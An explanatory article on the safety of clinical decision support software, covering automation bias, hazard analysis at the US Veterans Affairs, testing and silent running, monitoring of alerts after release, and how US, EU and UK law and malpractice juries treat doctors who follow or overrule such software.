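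Suppose that software fails to warn about a dangerous drug for 100 of 100,000 patients. Doctors would miss the danger in 49 of those 100 cases if they performed like the students without alerts, and in 78 if they performed like the students with a missing alert. If years of reliable alerts had left them catching only 1 in 20, they would miss it in 95. The prescribing experiment supports the first two figures for students, but a simulation that lasts an afternoon cannot rule out the third.

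Early evidence suggests that long use of AI affects doctors' own skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, doctors who use such software may become less able to notice what it misses.

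Planted errors also differ from many real exceptions, because a researcher has to choose errors with a known right answer and, for a fair test, give participants the means to find it. In the prescribing experiment, participants could have identified every dangerous drug by checking the drug reference. A doctor whose penicillin-allergic patient has an empty allergy field has no such reference, though asking the patient might reveal the allergy. Before 2002, doctors had nothing they could check before giving a patient the first dose of abacavir.

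## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

Clinicians catch too few wrong recommendations to be the only safeguard, so developers and hospitals also have to look for exceptions. Before release, they can analyse the rules, test them on invented patients and run the software without showing its advice to clinicians. After release, they can watch what happens to real patients.

### For whom would this be fatal?

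Ordinary software testing checks whether a rule runs as written. Hazard analysis starts from a harm, such as a patient's death, and works backwards to the ways the system could cause it. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, applied one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

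The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a record that does not reflect the patient's condition. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each action in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for what might cause each one.

Developers can apply the same four headings to a single recommendation by asking which patients it would be fatal for. This table shows the results for a beta blocker after a heart attack. The examples are illustrative and do not come from the VA analysis.

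| How the action can be unsafe | Patient who could die |
|---|---|
| The software does not recommend the drug | Someone who needs it but looks treated because of beta blocker eye drops |
| The software recommends the drug | Someone who already takes carvedilol or has severe asthma |
| The recommendation comes too early or too late | Someone whose blood pressure is still dangerously low after the heart attack |
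| The treatment stops too soon or lasts too long | Someone whose drug disappears from the discharge list, since stopping suddenly can bring on another heart attack |

Each entry leads to a safety requirement, such as that the software must never recommend a beta blocker to someone who takes a drug with that effect. The developers then ask how the software could break the requirement. For carvedilol, they examine how the software looks up drug classes, which is where the alert in Stone's case failed.

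Hazard analysis can identify exceptions that haven't been encoded, because a participant may know about them, and ways a record could lose a fact. It cannot identify unknown exceptions, and even its list of known dangers is never complete, as Thomas and colleagues say of their own lists.

### What the analysis found at Veterans Affairs

The VA analysis was mainly about how the organisation creates and maintains its rules. Thomas and colleagues identified seven systemic factors that allow faults to arise or persist.

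| Factor | Finding |
|---|---|
| Unused, delayed and missing feedback | Nobody monitors the data on overrides and false alerts, and detailed logs disappear after 30 days |
| Reactive instead of proactive work | The IT team learns of a broken rule mainly when a clinician chooses to report it |
| Resource constraints | Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, and computing power is limited |
| Inadequate oversight | Neither the VA nor its software supplier performs an effective hazard analysis, and no government rule seems to require one |
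| Competing priorities | Medical specialties, and the Department of Defense, which shares the system, want different rules |
| No clinical owner for the rules | Nobody tracks guideline changes or checks whether a rule still works |
| Inadequate learning from past events | Investigators do not tell the IT team their findings, even when a rule caused the harm |

Staffing alone makes regular review unrealistic. Each person is responsible for at least 1,000 rules, so reviewing each one for an hour a year would take more than half of a working year.

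People inside an organisation find it harder to notice that rules have no owner, because many clinicians assume the IT team owns them. The team builds and repairs the rules but does not judge whether they are still good medicine. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced users do some of this informally. The VA carefully records why it approved each rule, which many organisations fail to do, but it does not link that record to the rule in use. When a guideline changes, nobody can easily find the rules that depend on it.

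About a third of the rules come from the software supplier, and some are several versions out of date. Changes to drug or test codes have disrupted these rules, as happened with the amiodarone alert in Boston. The VA writes extra rules to fill gaps in the supplier's, and the next update can break those extra rules.

Several of the scenarios show how the software could miss a known exception. A doctor types a patient's drug as free text, expecting the software to find it there, but no interaction alert appears. An outside clinic records a drug under a different code, and again no alert appears. An overloaded server skips a check without any notification.

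The analysis relies heavily on interviews and covers one organisation. It does not show how often each scenario occurs or how many patients it has harmed, and nobody has yet shown that the recommended changes reduce harm at the VA. Thomas and colleagues also cite a 2004 engineering paper in which fixing an error once a system was in operation cost up to 1,500 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage. That figure is a poor guide to hospital rules, because a programmer can sometimes correct one in a day, and the harm to patients before anyone notices an error matters more than the expense of fixing it.

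### Tests on deliberately unusual patients

A hazard analysis also helps testers choose test cases. For Stone's alert, they could invent one patient on carvedilol, one on labetalol and one who uses beta blocker eye drops, and write down the right answer for each before running the software. A random sample of real patients might not include anyone taking these drugs.

Testers can also start with a patient for whom the default is right and change one fact at a time. They might add an allergy, empty the allergy field or enter a weight of 7 kg instead of 70 kg. If the advice stays the same when it should change, the software is ignoring that fact.

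The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a clinician has to decide the right advice for each. Hazard analysis helps testers choose the combinations that could kill a patient. Staff also need to repeat the tests after every software upgrade or change of codes, because a rule that passed last year may no longer work.

Only a study of real patients can show how often the software will be wrong in practice, because testers choose the patients in tests like these. Many products reach the market without a good study. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. The missing studies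 may not explain the whole difference, because companies that skip them may also be careless in other ways.

### Silent running

In silent running, the software processes the records of current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its advice. Researchers later compare the advice with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. This tests the software on real records, including their gaps and odd entries, without its mistakes harming anyone.

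Reviewing the disagreements takes a lot of work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared software findings with radiologists' reports on 25,104 past chest X-rays and found differences in 5,289. A radiologist supplied by the software company judged that the original report had missed a clinically relevant finding in 47 of these, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. A silent run with similar results would require reviewing about 150 disagreements for every confirmed miss.

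Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that software and doctors share. Before DPYD testing, software that silently recommended the standard dose of fluorouracil would have matched the oncologist's choice for nearly every patient whom that dose killed. Only comparing the recommendations with the patients' outcomes could have revealed a problem.

A silent run also raises an ethical question when the hidden advice is right. In the first Penda study in Kenya, a young adult died after a model running in the background had produced red alerts that nobody could see. Before starting a silent run, a hospital should decide who will review the most serious hidden alerts and how soon. Acting on them makes the comparison with normal care less clean, but preventing a death matters much more.

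Silent running cannot show whether clinicians will notice an alert, trust it too much or tire of it. Like most validation studies, it also usually covers too few patients to rule out very rare harm.

### Watching the system after release

Once the software is in use, the simplest check is to count how often each alert fires. If an alert normally fires 100 times a day, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about 10, the square root of 100. A fall to 60 would be a strong sign of a fault.

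The rarer the danger, the harder it is to monitor an alert by counting how often it fires. If a working alert fires twice a year on average, the chance that it stays silent for a whole year is e⁻², or about 14%. That chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold for suspecting a fault, only after 18 months of silence.

For these alerts, a hospital can keep a fictitious patient in a copy of the live system and check every night that the right alert appears. Staff need to re-enter the patient's drugs each time. In the Boston failure, the alert still appeared for patients with the old amiodarone code, so a check using a fictitious patient created years earlier would have missed the problem.

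Monitoring can cause alert fatigue too. If the VA checked all 4,000 rules daily and flagged any count more than three standard deviations from normal, chance alone would produce about 11 flags a day for its three or four staff. They would have to focus on the rules whose failure could kill a patient. They would also need to keep logs for longer than 30 days, because a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert looks normal in any single month.

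Override data need similar care. The VA's systems record an override rate of about 90%, but this includes informational alerts whose only button is "OK". If 600 of 1,000 alerts were of this kind and the system counted 900 overrides, clinicians would have overridden 300 of the 400 alerts that offered a choice, or 75%.

#### Why reports miss most harm

A report reaches the people who maintain the rules only if someone notices the harm, suspects the software, takes the time to report it and sends the report to the right team. If staff notice half of all harmful errors, suspect the software in 30% of those and report 20% of their suspicions, only 3% of the errors produce a report. The Swiss figures on methotrexate suggest a similarly small share.

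Staff are least likely to report rare exceptions and missing alerts, since both are hard to notice in the first place.

Apart from research on the drug itself, only monitoring after release can find an unknown exception, because nobody can list it as a hazard or write a test for it in advance. Monitoring also finds exceptions that did not exist at release, for example when a new drug interacts with an old one. Hospitals usually have to pool their reports to find these exceptions, because a single hospital may see a case only once in many years, as a single Swiss pharmacy may with methotrexate errors.

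### How one death becomes a new rule

Suppose a VA patient on warfarin dies of bleeding after a doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The interaction alert did not fire because an outside clinic had prescribed the warfarin and recorded it under another code. If the investigators conclude only that the doctor overlooked the warfarin, the software stays unchanged and the next such patient faces the same danger.

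The investigators therefore also need to find out whether a rule existed and whether it could read the necessary fact. In this case, the remedy is to configure the software to recognize the outside code. Staff can then search for other patients with that code who are taking both drugs, which may prevent a second death within hours.

If no rule exists, someone has to write one. At the VA, a council of clinicians from the relevant specialty requests the rule, and the IT team decides whether it is technically possible and, if so, builds it. Thomas and colleagues write that even after everyone has agreed, the request may wait weeks behind federal mandates and security repairs, or the finished rule may never reach one hospital because someone left that hospital off the list.

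A single death is weak evidence of how common the exception is. Before adding a hard stop, the hospital should estimate how many ordinary patients the stop would delay.

The new rule is another default and will have its own exceptions. One VA rule automatically updates the weight that the software uses to calculate doses. Staff on hospital wards value it because doctors often forget to enter this weight and nurses are not allowed to. But cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed during a course of chemotherapy. When a patient is weighed at a primary care clinic, the rule changes the weight, and staff have to review the chemotherapy plan again by hand. A sensible exception would leave the weight unchanged while such a plan is active.

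### What American law requires

In the United States, much decision support needs no approval from the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in guidance dated 29 January:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
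- It uses medical information about the patient or general sources such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the software show relevant unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Software that did this for penicillin would tell the doctor if the allergy field was blank. This directly addresses the closed-world assumption, but the guidance is not binding. Like any check for missing inputs, it also cannot catch an exception that was never encoded.

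When a decision is urgent, the FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of the software's recommendation. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke can therefore fall outside device regulation, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot. Developers can still legally offer software for urgent decisions if they meet the requirements for devices.

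Warnings about drug interactions and allergies generally fall outside device regulation. One of the FDA's examples is an alert that a patient with asthma should not receive certain beta blockers. The hospital and its supplier may be the only ones who test the rules in such software.

#### The dispute over single recommendations

Until January 2026, the FDA expected unregulated software to offer a list of options. It still holds that software that gives a single recommendation directs the clinician's judgment and is therefore a device. But it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

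Law firms disagree about how much this changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes major changes of interpretation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has kept its reading of the statute and only relaxed enforcement. The wording of the guidance supports Covington's view. The FDA can withdraw its leniency for a product or a whole category, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, so a cautious developer will still collect evidence for each single recommendation.

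Supporters of the change say that the old policy made software worse. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives where guidelines supported only one treatment. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the change as getting out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. Some evidence supports their side. In the radiology experiment described earlier, doctors agreed with wrong answers more often when GPT-4 gave five diagnoses than when it gave one.

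Critics object that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) warns that developers will decide for themselves when one recommendation is enough, under commercial pressure, while doctors remain liable for the result. In one of the FDA's examples, software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but a rare exception is improbable by definition. The FDA does not say how improbable a fatal alternative must be before software may leave it out.

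The revision also removed automation bias and urgency from the criterion about supporting a decision. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a transcript of a public briefing in March, confirms that the agency still considers both when it judges whether independent review is possible. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) interprets the removal as a way for more software to escape regulation. However, software has to meet all four criteria to do so, so this change by itself probably exempts few products.

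LLMs fit the review requirement poorly. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that the reasons a model gives are themselves output and may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. The citation problem is more serious for doctors, because they can judge a recommendation without knowing how the model works if they can check the cited guideline against the patient's record. But checking every citation could take longer than making the decision without the model.

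The FDA is considering separate rules for devices that use generative AI, including LLMs. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency has received hundreds of comments. The American Medical Association wants oversight to depend on each product's risk.

### European and British duties

European Union law covers more of this software than United States law does. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a 2017 court ruling confirmed that software that uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses can be a medical device. Such software may need no review in the United States.

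Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs by default to Class IIa, a fairly low risk class. It moves to Class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, even if such harm is rare. But the classification depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, and a company can describe its product as merely informing doctors even if they nearly always follow its advice.

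AI that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone helps little.

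Article 14 does not yet apply to these products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Simple alerts will probably never come under Article 14, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

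General chatbots are another gap. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* reports that 72% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, and that much of this use involved consumer tools not approved as medical devices. A doctor who asks such a tool about a dose lacks the protections that device law is meant to provide.

England's National Health Service comes closest to requiring the analysis that the VA lacked. Its two clinical safety standards are DCB0129, for companies that make health software, and DCB0160, for organisations that use it. Both require a clinician trained in safety to oversee a hazard log and a written argument that the software is safe enough. DCB0160 matters because a hospital can create a hazard in a well-designed product, for instance by changing the default dosing frequency for methotrexate.

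Users of the two standards rate each hazard by its severity and its likelihood. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore receive a rating that requires no further action if death is very unlikely. Whether this is reasonable depends on the quality of the likelihood estimate, which may be little more than a guess for an exception that nobody has counted.

### Blame and the cost of disagreeing

Courts decide whether a clinician used the software properly. Few malpractice cases have involved AI, and most claims are settled privately, so researchers have put the question to mock jurors. *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports one such experiment.

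AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a hypothetical case. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI system flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the undetected bleed and causes permanent brain damage.

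The 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

| How the radiologist read the scan | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, knowing about the flag | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
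| Twice, before and after seeing the flag | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 33. Reading the scan twice brought the figure close to the one for cases without AI. The participants judged the same mistake and the same injury, so the difference came from how the radiologist worked.

Real juries might decide differently, because they hear from experts and discuss the case with each other, whereas these participants read a short text online. The experiment also covered only cases in which the AI was right, so it does not show how jurors would judge a doctor who read a scan twice when the AI had missed the bleed too.

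Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because wrongly disagreeing will count against them. Patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests and treatment.

Yet a radiologist who rejects a software flag is usually right. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, software wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without a bleed, while radiologists wrongly reported a bleed in only 0.17%. The radiologists missed 1.09% of the bleeds, all of which the software detected. If 100 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the software would flag about 96 of them and 114 scans without one. The radiologists would correctly reject about 113 flags and wrongly reject one.

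Radiologists can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a flag for a bleed, but only a wrong rejection is likely to end up in court. If fear of a lawsuit led them to accept every flag, they would catch one more bleed but also report a bleed in 113 patients who had none. Some of those patients would be having a stroke caused by a clot, and a doctor who believed the report would withhold the drug that could help them. Accepting the flag is the wrong default for these patients, who need a radiologist willing to overrule it.

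Telling jurors how often the software is wrong may reduce the pressure on doctors to agree with it. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A hospital that measures and publishes its software's error rates would therefore also help its doctors defend reasonable disagreements with the software.

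Groups representing doctors and hospitals want to shift more of the responsibility to developers, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is strongest for unencoded exceptions, because a developer can compare the rules with medical knowledge and a busy doctor usually cannot. It is weaker for an unrecorded exception, such as an allergy that nobody asked about, because the clinic was better placed to discover it. Nobody could have prevented the first death from an unknown exception, so the fairer legal question is who had the information to recognise the pattern before later deaths.
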